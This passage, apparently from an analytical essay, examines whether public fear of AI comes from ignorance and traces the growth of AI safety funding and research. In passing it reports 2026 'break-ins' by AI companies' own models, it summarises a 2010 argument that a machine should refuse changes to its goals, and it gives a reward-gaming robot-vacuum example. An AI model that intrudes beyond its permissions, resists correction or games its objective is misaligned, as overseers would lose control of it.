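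Opinion may have shifted by late 2026. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed the intrusions by their own models.

The three surveys used different questions and different respondents, so they don't establish a trend. A researcher who rejected "as quickly as possible" in 2024 could still have opposed any deliberate slowdown. "Slowing or stopping" also combines a modest request with a drastic one, and people who feel strongly about a slowdown are more likely to complete a survey that mentions it. A month earlier, nearly two-thirds of Americans polled had said AI was developing too fast, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving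 too fast* (2026) describes. But if the November figure is even roughly right for the field, a researcher who blames that opinion on ignorance would have to say the same about many of his colleagues.

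## Whether public concern comes from lack of knowledge

For 70 years, AI researchers have said that people worry about AI because they don't understand it. If that is right, people who understand AI better should worry less, explaining it should calm people down, and the keenest viewers of science fiction should be among the most frightened. Researchers have tested each of these predictions. The tests can show whether the explanation fits the public, but not whether AI is dangerous.

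### Scientific knowledge and attitudes to technology

The broadest test covers science in general. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. In each survey, people took a short quiz, with true-or-false statements such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves", and gave their views on science or a particular technology.

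After allowing for age, sex and education, the average coefficient between scientific knowledge and favourable attitudes to science was 0.08. Someone who knows more science than 84% of the population would typically be keener on it than about 53%. Knowledge accounts for less than 1% of the differences in people's attitudes (0.08² = 0.0064).

The link between knowledge and attitudes depended on the subject. It was stronger for attitudes to science as a whole (0.14) and about as strong for nuclear power, but practically zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology did predict attitudes to GM food, with a coefficient of about 0.07 if one adds up the figures in the model. Scientists who blamed opposition to GM crops on the belief that ordinary tomatoes have no genes had therefore noticed a real but very weak connection.

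Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later found a positive link between knowledge and approval of science in all but one of 144 countries. This counts against critics who treat the deficit model as simply false, but it gives the model's defenders only limited support, because a widespread link can still be small. Allum and colleagues avoided claiming that knowledge causes approval. People who already like science may learn more about it.

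### What people know about AI

Attitudes to AI could be different, since few people learned about it at school. Most earlier researchers had asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI, so Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) wrote tests of that knowledge for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They then looked at who wanted to use AI.

In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to let an AI devise a recipe, plan a business or train new staff. In another study, people with lower scores reported having used AI more often in the past six months. Between 64% and 74% of respondents in four informal polls predicted the opposite, that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, and all of them said they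 would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program can predict whether a joke is funny, someone who knows little about AI may assume it has a sense of humour and be impressed, while someone who knows more will think of patterns in data. When the researchers asked about tasks that obviously need no human qualities, the result reversed, and people who knew more about AI were keener.

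However, people can be willing to use AI and still fear it. In the fifth study, 1,000 people answered 17 questions about AI and then rated how much they feared that it would turn against humans, make them obsolete or take away their humanity. People who knew less were more afraid of AI and thought it was less capable, but they were still slightly keener to have it in their lives.

This is some of the best evidence for the misperception claim, because it connects tested knowledge of AI with the fears that researchers have blamed on ignorance. But again the effect is small. Each extra correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so someone who got 15 questions right would be about half a point less afraid than someone who got 10. Knowledge accounts for a little over 1% of the variation in fear. *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, the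 same researchers' summary for the American Marketing Association, describes knowledgeable consumers as more critical of AI and more focused on its limits and ethical problems. That seems inconsistent with their own data, in which those consumers rated AI as both more capable and more ethical.

Other surveys have found no link between knowledge and perceived risk. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Among people who had not gone beyond high school, 48.3% chose one of the two highest answers, compared with 49.2% of those with some college education and 48.1% of those with a four-year degree. Education doesn't directly measure knowledge of AI, but if ignorance in general made people fearful, one would expect these groups to differ. *Public perceptions of AI-driven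 decision-making in healthcare* (2026) did measure AI literacy, and unexpectedly found it unrelated to how risky people thought medical AI was. Patients seemed to care more about whether the doctor could work with the system than about how well they understood it themselves.

Some British evidence points the other way. According to ITPro's *UK gov says media reports to blame for public distrust of AI*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, found that people with a poorer grasp of technology tended to be more worried about AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from North America and Europe and concluded that people who understand more are often more optimistic, though they can also be more worried about certain risks or uses. Knowledge probably does make people a little less afraid of AI on average, but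 far too many knowledgeable people are afraid of it for ignorance to be the main cause.

### Whether using AI makes people comfortable with it

Perhaps people need experience of AI more than facts about it. The strongest figures for this view come from an Ipsos poll of 3,727 British adults in early summer 2025, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. In the poll, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it every week.

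This gap is much bigger than any of the differences between people who know more and less about AI. But people choose whether to use AI, and someone who thinks it is dangerous has a good reason not to. In the same poll, 38% named a lack of trust in AI's outputs as the main barrier to adopting it, more than named any other barrier. If distrust keeps people from using AI, the weekly users will be those who trusted it in the first place. *What the UK Thinks About AI*, the Tony Blair Institute's report based on the poll, also notes that even people with good personal experiences of AI remain concerned about its effects on society.

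One way to separate the two explanations is to watch what happens as more people start using it. Suppose that 20% of a country uses AI weekly, that 26% of those users see it as a risk, and that 56% of everyone else does. The national figure is then

0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 56% = 50%.

If use spreads to half the population and calms the new users as much as the old ones, the figure should fall to 41%.

Concern about AI has risen slightly in Britain. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a survey of 2,055 adults in June 2026. The share who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52%, and the share who thought the opposite fell from 38% to 34%. The change is small and may have causes other than experience with chatbots, including a great deal of bad news about AI, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity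 reduced concern. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, an earlier wave of a regular survey, had also found that people became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as their understanding and experience of it grew.

The King's survey also found that 42% of people deliberately limited their use of AI, most often because of concerns about privacy and security. Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers, complained that companies often assume that "people most familiar with it will like it most". The youngest adults are the clearest exception. In the full report, *AI*, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) found that Generation Z was more likely than older groups to use AI regularly and was overwhelmingly confident in using it, but was also more likely to limit its use and to see more risks than benefits. Eom and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where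 57% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI very risky for society, compared with 44% of those over 65.

People also distinguish between risks to themselves and risks to society. In the American survey, 24% thought AI would be very risky for them personally, half as many as thought so for society. A student may learn from experience that a chatbot explains chemistry well, but she can't learn from that whether AI will help someone fake a video of a politician.

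### What an hour of information did at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

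Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
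|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all.

Nine of the 15 relative newcomers became more worried and none became less worried. If each person who changed their mind had been equally likely to go either way, all nine would have become more worried only once in 512 events like this. The experts' result is much weaker. Only two of the ten changed their minds. Both became less worried, which would happen by chance one time in four. Two people are too few to show that expertise makes people less worried.

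The average estimate rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Kestin and Soares report a larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people crossing a boundary could move the median by 20 points.

The audience was also unusual. People who attend an evening talk with that title are probably more worried than their neighbours. For comparison, AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Half the audience is missing from the matched results, and those who stayed to the end may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers running the survey.

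The event does show that information can make people more worried. A talk by a reassuring researcher might have had the opposite effect, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines also suggest that people respond to what they have just heard. When the AAAI panel advised educating the public in 2009, it assumed that this would reduce concern. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who had barely heard of them. If concern came from misperception, we would expect the newcomers to have arrived more frightened.

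### Films, "killer robots" and the press

How much science fiction people watch predicts what they think of AI, robots and gene editing, which gives some support to those who blame it for public concern. But this doesn't show that the films changed anyone's views, because people who choose to watch them differ from people who don't. Nor does it show that viewers are more afraid. In one study, psychologists showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film felt they understood such machines better, and this feeling was associated with more openness towards them. AI researchers have complained less about friendly robots in fiction than about murderous ones.

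Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human order, call them "killer robots", so the dispute over these weapons is a good place to look for the effect of fiction. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined whether the frightening name caused the public's opposition. Some people in a survey read about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and others about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. Their support didn't change with the name. She concluded that the campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

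Her result rules out the label as the cause, but films could still be the cause, since someone who has seen *The Terminator* may well think of it on reading the words "fully autonomous weapons". In a later survey experiment on the same dispute, which they described on Good Authority, researchers therefore asked about science fiction itself. Their data are part of the evidence that watching it predicts attitudes to robots. Even so, a person could have reasons unrelated to films for objecting to a machine deciding whom to kill, such as not knowing whom to punish when it kills the wrong person.

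Fast and Horvitz found mostly optimistic newspaper coverage, which counts against blaming the press. But the articles they studied came from the *New York Times*, which is less sensational than many newspapers, and readers may remember one frightening article better than ten cheerful ones.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It found that people's media habits and politics predicted their views of AI much less well than their views of climate science, which is another reason to doubt that the media are the main cause.

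### Risks, benefits and trust

If knowledge, experience and films explain so little, researchers and the public must disagree for some other reason. beSpacific's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2025 Pew Research Center report that compared the two groups. Experts were far more positive about AI's future effects, including on jobs. But both groups wanted more personal control over how AI affected them, and both worried that government oversight would be too lax, a worry that in the experts' case can hardly come from not knowing how AI works.

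Pew's result resembles the University College London team's British comparison, in which researchers and the public disagreed more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Similarly, in the American survey, people with degrees saw as much risk in AI as everyone else but were more likely to expect great benefits (28%, compared with 21% of those with no more than a high school education).

A study from 2024 was designed to pull these judgments apart. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts and members of the public rated 71 short scenarios about the future of AI. For each one they judged how likely it was, how risky, how beneficial, and how good or bad overall. The title gives the main result, that the two groups differed on risk, benefit and value. Only the first of the four judgments is a plain forecast that events will prove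 right or wrong. The last depends partly on how much weight a person gives to risk:

value = benefit − *w* × risk

Suppose an engineer and a nurse both score a new system 6 for benefit and 8 for risk. If the engineer gives risk half the weight of benefit (*w* = 0.5), he gets 6 − 4 = 2 and is in favour. If the nurse weighs them equally (*w* = 1), she gets 6 − 8 = −2 and is against. They disagree only about how much weight to give risk, so a course in machine learning would not settle the argument.

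Trust also affects public concern. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than the other two groups, mainly because they believed AI science was having unintended consequences. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports that AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.62 for climate scientists. This scepticism barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while AI spread through daily life. People in the GM food dispute had also worried most about unpredicted effects. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 70% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences, though 52% also expected valuable ones.

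This disagreement is about facts as well as values. Whether AI scientists deserve trust is partly a factual question, and so is whether a warehouse worker will lose her job, and people can be wrong about both. The public also seems to think facts matter. Asked how future debates on AI policy should divide their attention, Americans gave 57% to the science and 42% to the public's values.

### The American polls of 2026

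By the autumn of 2026, after the break-ins by AI companies' models, pollsters were regularly asking Americans whether AI was moving too fast. Hendrix collected five national polls from that year, each worded differently.

| Poll | Date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
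| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What US AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep going at the current pace, or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Whether AI technology in the US was developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
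| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Whether AI was "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, yet 55% of respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down in the first and 77% in the second. Sampling error, about three points in each poll, can't explain the gap. Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety and made the pause sound temporary, which gave people a reason to choose it and made the choice less drastic. A politician who wants to claim that three-quarters of Americans support a slowdown should mention that wording.

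But even the lowest figure is a majority, and the Fox poll found a majority in January, months before the break-ins became public. Concern also crosses party lines. In three of the four polls with a breakdown by party, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The exception was the CBS poll, in which 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. IBM tried to calm the same fear in the 1950s. None of these polls tested what people knew about AI, so they can't show whether the worried majority was well informed. But "too fast" is a judgment about whether companies and governments are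 keeping up, so nobody can mark it wrong the way they could mark an answer to a factual question about lasers.

### Where the public is mistaken

People still get plenty wrong about AI. In the survey by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 32% of British respondents were uncomfortable with AI recommending web pages in search results, one of its most ordinary uses. Many of them presumably search the web without worrying about it. The traditional complaint that the public misunderstands AI is fair here, since the word "AI" seems to have frightened people more than the technology itself did. Tully and colleagues' less knowledgeable participants also underestimated what AI could do.

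Most of the mistaken answers in Eom and colleagues' survey overestimated AI. About 26% of Americans thought generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could tell true from false, and 22% thought it could make the right decisions without human supervision. No prompt can guarantee a true answer, but 18% agreed that a well-written one would always get the truth out of an AI, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed. But about three-quarters knew that an AI can sound definite and still be wrong, and 53% said they had caught one giving a false answer that sounded real.

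The same survey asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 42% agreed. This idea was an IBM slogan in the 1950s, and many people evidently still believe it. The break-ins in the summer after the survey showed how badly it can mislead.

People also notice some faults much more easily than others. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, most of them based on real incidents. In one, Waso invents a local law that lets you move your fence two feet into the neighbour's garden. In another, it answers a question about current events by reproducing long passages from a newspaper that charges its readers. Participants were widely aware that chatbots make things up, a fault visible in the answers themselves. They were often unaware of problems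 that begin earlier, when developers decide what data to collect and when to release a product. Teaching people about those problems would fill a gap in their knowledge and give many of them a new reason for concern.

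## Effects on research priorities and funding

In 2014 two small organisations did almost all of the world's work on AI safety and together spent $1.75 million on it, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. For 2026, the donors listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expected to give about $1.8 billion, roughly a thousand times as much, though that total includes some guesses and counts some money twice. AI also improved enormously in those twelve years, and a foundation that ignored AI safety in 2014 may have had very little to fund. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that reassurance from AI researchers had held back funding for decades, or that the money came because people stopped believing it.

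### What would count as evidence

The shortage of papers from around 2010 on how people could keep control of a very capable machine doesn't show what caused it. A computer scientist who considered studying the subject then may have worked on something else because her colleagues told her it belonged in films, or because she had no such machine to experiment on and no idea where to start. She would have published nothing about it in either case.

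The best evidence that the misperception claim affected research would be a decision that cites it, such as a funder's letter rejecting a proposal on the grounds that fears about AI came from science fiction. Nobody seems to have published one. Testimony from funders and applicants is weaker but still useful, especially when they describe their own decisions rather than guess at other people's. We can also check whether research increased when the claim lost credibility, though this only works if nothing else important changed at the same time.

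The neglect has at least four other explanations. Researchers had no AI systems capable enough to study, and no agreed methods for studying the ones they imagined. Problems such as privacy and the safety of self-driving cars were more urgent. After two AI winters, many researchers also avoided speculating about the distant future.

The effects of the misperception claim are especially hard to separate from those of the fear of another AI winter. A researcher who dreaded hype had reason both to calm the public and to avoid working on AI risk herself. That fear could have caused both the reassurance and the neglect, without either one causing the other.

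### Who worked on loss of control before 2015

The two organisations were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, formerly called the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (August 2015) puts MIRI's 2014 income at $1.24 million. FHI had an annual budget of about $1 million, which also covered its work on other threats to humanity. By comparison, the division of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that covers AI spent $195 million in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*.

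MIRI's early plans help to explain why so few machine learning researchers joined in. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) agreed with the AAAI panel that a robot rebellion was "the stuff of science fiction". To address the danger of badly chosen goals, it proposed building a machine with good goals that would stay the same while the machine rewrote its own code.

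They illustrated this with Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Similarly, a machine with good goals should refuse any change that would give it bad ones, provided it can predict the results. The hard part is giving it good goals to begin with. Human values are complicated, so the machine might have to learn them by observing people.

In 2010 this was mostly a matter of logic and philosophy. Nobody had a machine that could rewrite itself in this way, and the nearest things were what the paper called "theoretical toy systems". A researcher who trained programs and measured the results would have found little to measure. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the institute was too small to do all the work. They also expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI got closer, so even the people who were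 most worried accepted part of the case for waiting.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became the field's largest funder, had started to investigate why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with the arguments about AI risk. Its staff paused the investigation when they heard about a conference on the subject, so it does not help decide between the explanations.

In 2009 the AAAI panel wanted scientists who were comfortable about the risks to explain why. Six years later, the foundation reported that it had searched for people with sophisticated arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for, and had talked to senior computer scientists, including Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich from the panel. It found most of the arguments unconvincing. It agreed with Stuart Russell that many critics were rebutting the idea of angry, conscious machines and not the argument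 about badly chosen goals.

### The open letter and the first grants

After the conference in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, it didn't ask anyone to stop development. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the research that the letter supported and reported that more than 8,000 people had signed. The research topics included unemployment, legal liability and autonomous weapons as well as loss of control, so signing the letter doesn't show that a person was worried about superintelligence.

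Russell and colleagues described their agenda as a natural continuation of earlier efforts, including the AAAI panel. They quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for research on verifying how complex systems behave, but not its advice to reassure the public.

They also explained why verification alone would not be enough. A proof that a system is safe has the form

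if φ, then ψ

where φ is an assumption about the world and ψ is a requirement on the system's behaviour. The proof can be correct and the system can still do harm, either because φ is false or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by emptying its dirt onto the floor and cleaning it up again, over and over. An engineer could prove that the robot meets its requirement perfectly. But she couldn't prove that it was the right requirement, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what people find desirable.

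Wiener's bottle factory would also pass a test of whether it met its stated requirements. The research that the AAAI panel recommended would therefore have dealt with only part of the problem, even if everyone had taken the advice. Russell and colleagues also wanted research on choosing the right requirements, on security, and on keeping people in control.

Some of the proposed safety methods were already part of ordinary AI research. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out what a person wants by watching what they do. The proposals cited a 2000 paper on it by Russell and Andrew Ng. So when Ng said in February 2015 that he could see nothing productive to do about evil AI, he had already helped develop one of the proposed methods, although he may never have thought of it as safety research. This weakens the explanation that nobody had any methods, though it leaves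 open whether the methods would work on a much more capable machine.

Russell and colleagues thanked several people for feedback, including Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich from the AAAI panel. They also thanked Dileep George, one of the researchers who reassured readers of *Popular Science* that same year. George evidently saw no conflict between reassuring the public and helping to plan the research.

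Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to fund AI safety research. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced the results of the first grant competition in July 2015. Almost 300 teams had applied for a total of nearly $100 million, more than 50 times what the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent the previous year. Reviewers picked 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years, including $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

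The institute found hundreds of applicants within months, which suggests that lack of money had kept academics away from the subject more than ridicule had. However, some applicants may have been more interested in the money than the subject. In a 2017 review of the programme, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become more concerned about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research without changing it.

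One of the reviewers was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In the summer of 2015 he worked at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist. Ng's low opinion of AI risk as a subject didn't stop Amodei from helping decide which research on it to fund. Amodei supported 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four were eventually funded.

The grants were small, many of them around $60,000 a year, which was less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. After a year and a half, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy believed that the programme had made AI safety research seem more legitimate and had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to think about it, but didn't know how large these effects were. It was judging a programme it had helped fund, and the institute's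 staff had reviewed its assessment before publication.

The most specific evidence of an effect concerns the NSF. Open Philanthropy believed that an NSF programme director, Hector Munoz-Avila, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection between the grants and a Pentagon programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but said it had no specific information about one.

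The NSF case shows that a public statement by respected researchers could bring in government money. It is reasonable to infer that many respected researchers saying the opposite might have kept money away, but the case does not show this. Before 2015 the subject lacked prestige because its main advocates worked outside mainstream AI, few of them had trained a machine learning system, and one of their two institutes was named after the singularity.

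### What funders said about reputation

In 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be one of its main priorities. It thought that AI and machine learning, "culturally and institutionally", gave researchers little incentive to engage with the risks. This is the nearest thing to testimony that the field's attitudes held back research. But researchers would also have little incentive in a field that had no opinion about AI risk and gave jobs and prizes for better scores on familiar tests.

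The foundation's staff had expected to meet many researchers who dismissed the risks, so they made a point of seeking out sceptics. They asked 35 researchers to talk and had spoken with 25 by the time of the announcement. Only "a couple" were very sceptical. Most had not spent much time on the subject and seemed broadly supportive. A few prominent researchers who the staff thought might be highly sceptical had declined. Even if all ten they hadn't spoken with were firmly opposed, that would make 12 out of 35, or about a third.

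The sample is small, and people may be polite to a foundation that is about to give away money. Still, it suggests that most researchers neglected the subject because they had never thought much about it. Reassurance could have contributed, since people seldom investigate a danger that their colleagues call imaginary, but they also seldom investigate things unrelated to their jobs.

Open Philanthropy's biggest doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance. It changed its mind for two reasons, neither of which had much to do with whether the public was confused. It had come to believe there was at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world as much as the industrial revolution within 20 years, and conversations about technical problems had convinced it that researchers could start on some of them immediately.

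The foundation thought that exaggerated media coverage was giving the public an inaccurate picture, and feared that this would lead to premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile to the whole subject. Tegmark, who ran the institute that awarded Musk's money, expected the new *Terminator* film to distract people from the real issues, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Future of Life Institute awards $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks* (2015). Both funders accepted part of the claim that AI risk was a public misunderstanding, but they still paid for safety research.

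### Papers at the main conferences

By 2015 researchers could present such work at AI conferences. That year's AAAI conference included a workshop on AI and ethics, where Tegmark published a paper on friendly AI. In 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, ran a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with support from one of the new grants.

For several years, very little safety research was accepted to the main programmes of conferences, which are usually harder to get into than workshops. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that ICML and two other leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model sorted the papers by subject based on their titles and abstracts.

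| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT had been released in November 2022, and the misperception claim had lost much of its standing in the spring of 2023, when the statement on extinction was published. Because papers take months to write and review, 2024 was the first full year in which the conferences could reflect either event. The timing alone doesn't show which one mattered more.

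Grace's surveys offer some evidence on whether disapproval from colleagues held back safety research. Most of the rise in support for such research came before ChatGPT. If disapproval had been the main obstacle, safety papers should have become common as opinion changed. But in 2022, when two-thirds of the researchers who answered wanted more safety research, it made up only 1% of papers. The big rise in safety papers came after opinion had stopped changing much, when anyone could suddenly experiment on a capable language model.

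The subjects of the papers also fit this explanation. There are 286 papers on red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails, and 199 on safeguards. Only 27 are on agent foundations, the abstract kind of work that MIRI proposed in 2010. At that time, researchers could not have red-teamed a chatbot even if their colleagues had supported the idea.

The counts leave out reports, blog posts and papers that appeared only online, where a good deal of safety research is published. A change in vocabulary could explain some of the growth. If "AI safety" was an embarrassing label in 2019, authors would have described similar work as "robustness", and the language model might have put it in another category. In that case, the misperception claim would have affected what researchers called their work more than what they did.

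Most of the newer papers come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. A known safety organisation or funder supported five of the nine papers from 2019, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. Ordinary machine learning researchers had taken up the subject, most of them without money from its traditional donors.

A much broader count shows slower growth. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a loose definition of AI safety and covers all kinds of research articles with English titles and abstracts. It counts about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312%, but safety still made up about 2% of AI research.

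For comparison, articles on AI in medicine grew by 213% between 2019 and 2024, and articles on large language models grew by 886%, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Medical AI grew this much without having had a reputation as science fiction, so much of the growth in safety research on this broad count probably came from the growth of AI research as a whole.

The growth also varied by country. According to ETO's *AI safety*, the number of articles with authors in the United States rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the number with authors in China rose by 365%. Changes in what American professors told American newspapers probably don't explain most of that growth.

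### Where the money came from after 2015

Spending on AI safety roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to about $6.6 million in 2016. AI Impacts found more than 50 organisations with safety programmes in 2016. Estimates for later years are larger but not very precise. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates the 2024 total at $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later reported that it alone committed $168 million that year, though its figure includes security work and training people for the field.

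The foundation's giving has grown faster since then. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments of $351 million in 2025 and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One $160 million grant, for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is about 90 times what the whole field spent in 2014.

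Manifund's list shows other donors giving more too. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, to increase its giving from $60 million to $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, expects to increase its giving from $35 million to $64 million.

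Coefficient Giving said it was speeding up because many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, AI had become much more capable, particularly at writing software, and the leading companies' revenues were growing at an unprecedented rate. The foundation also wanted to prepare the field for new donors. It didn't mention public opinion or the collapse of earlier reassurances. The change in expert opinion may have had some influence, but by this account the experts had changed their minds because of what AI could do.

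Governments began funding AI safety later than private donors did. In 2023 the NSF started a programme on safe learning systems, with $20 million over two years, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. That April, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around that time, although Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 may well have reversed this. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round.

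Grants are a poor guide to what researchers study. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, got about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. It is also the most common subject among the safety papers at the three conferences, with 657 papers. Companies and universities presumably paid for most of this work out of their ordinary budgets. So even if reassurance discouraged some donors, it may not have prevented the research.

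### Whether reassurance helped the field

Reassurance may also have had good effects. Researchers who feared a backlash thought they were protecting work that would cure diseases and prevent accidents. The story of IBM's retreat around 1960 is the best-known case of public fear costing AI money, but there is little evidence for it.

Public research budgets show no obvious sign that funding was under threat. Funding for the NSF division that covers AI grew by about 9% a year over 21 years, or roughly sixfold. It was almost flat between 2015 and 2016, just after the warnings from Hawking and Musk, but the NSF requested 6% more the following year. A defender of reassurance could argue that funding continued because researchers had kept the public calm. Testing that would require evidence of what happens to funding when researchers stop reassuring the public.

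The years after 2023 come fairly close to a test of whether public fear reduces AI funding, since some of the most famous people in AI were telling the public that it might kill everyone. Bengio had worried in 2015 that fear would drive away investors. But after the heads of AI companies expressed that fear, their companies' revenues grew faster than ever. This doesn't prove that the same would have happened in 1960 or 2009, when AI had few useful products and a frightened politician could have cut its budget without upsetting customers.

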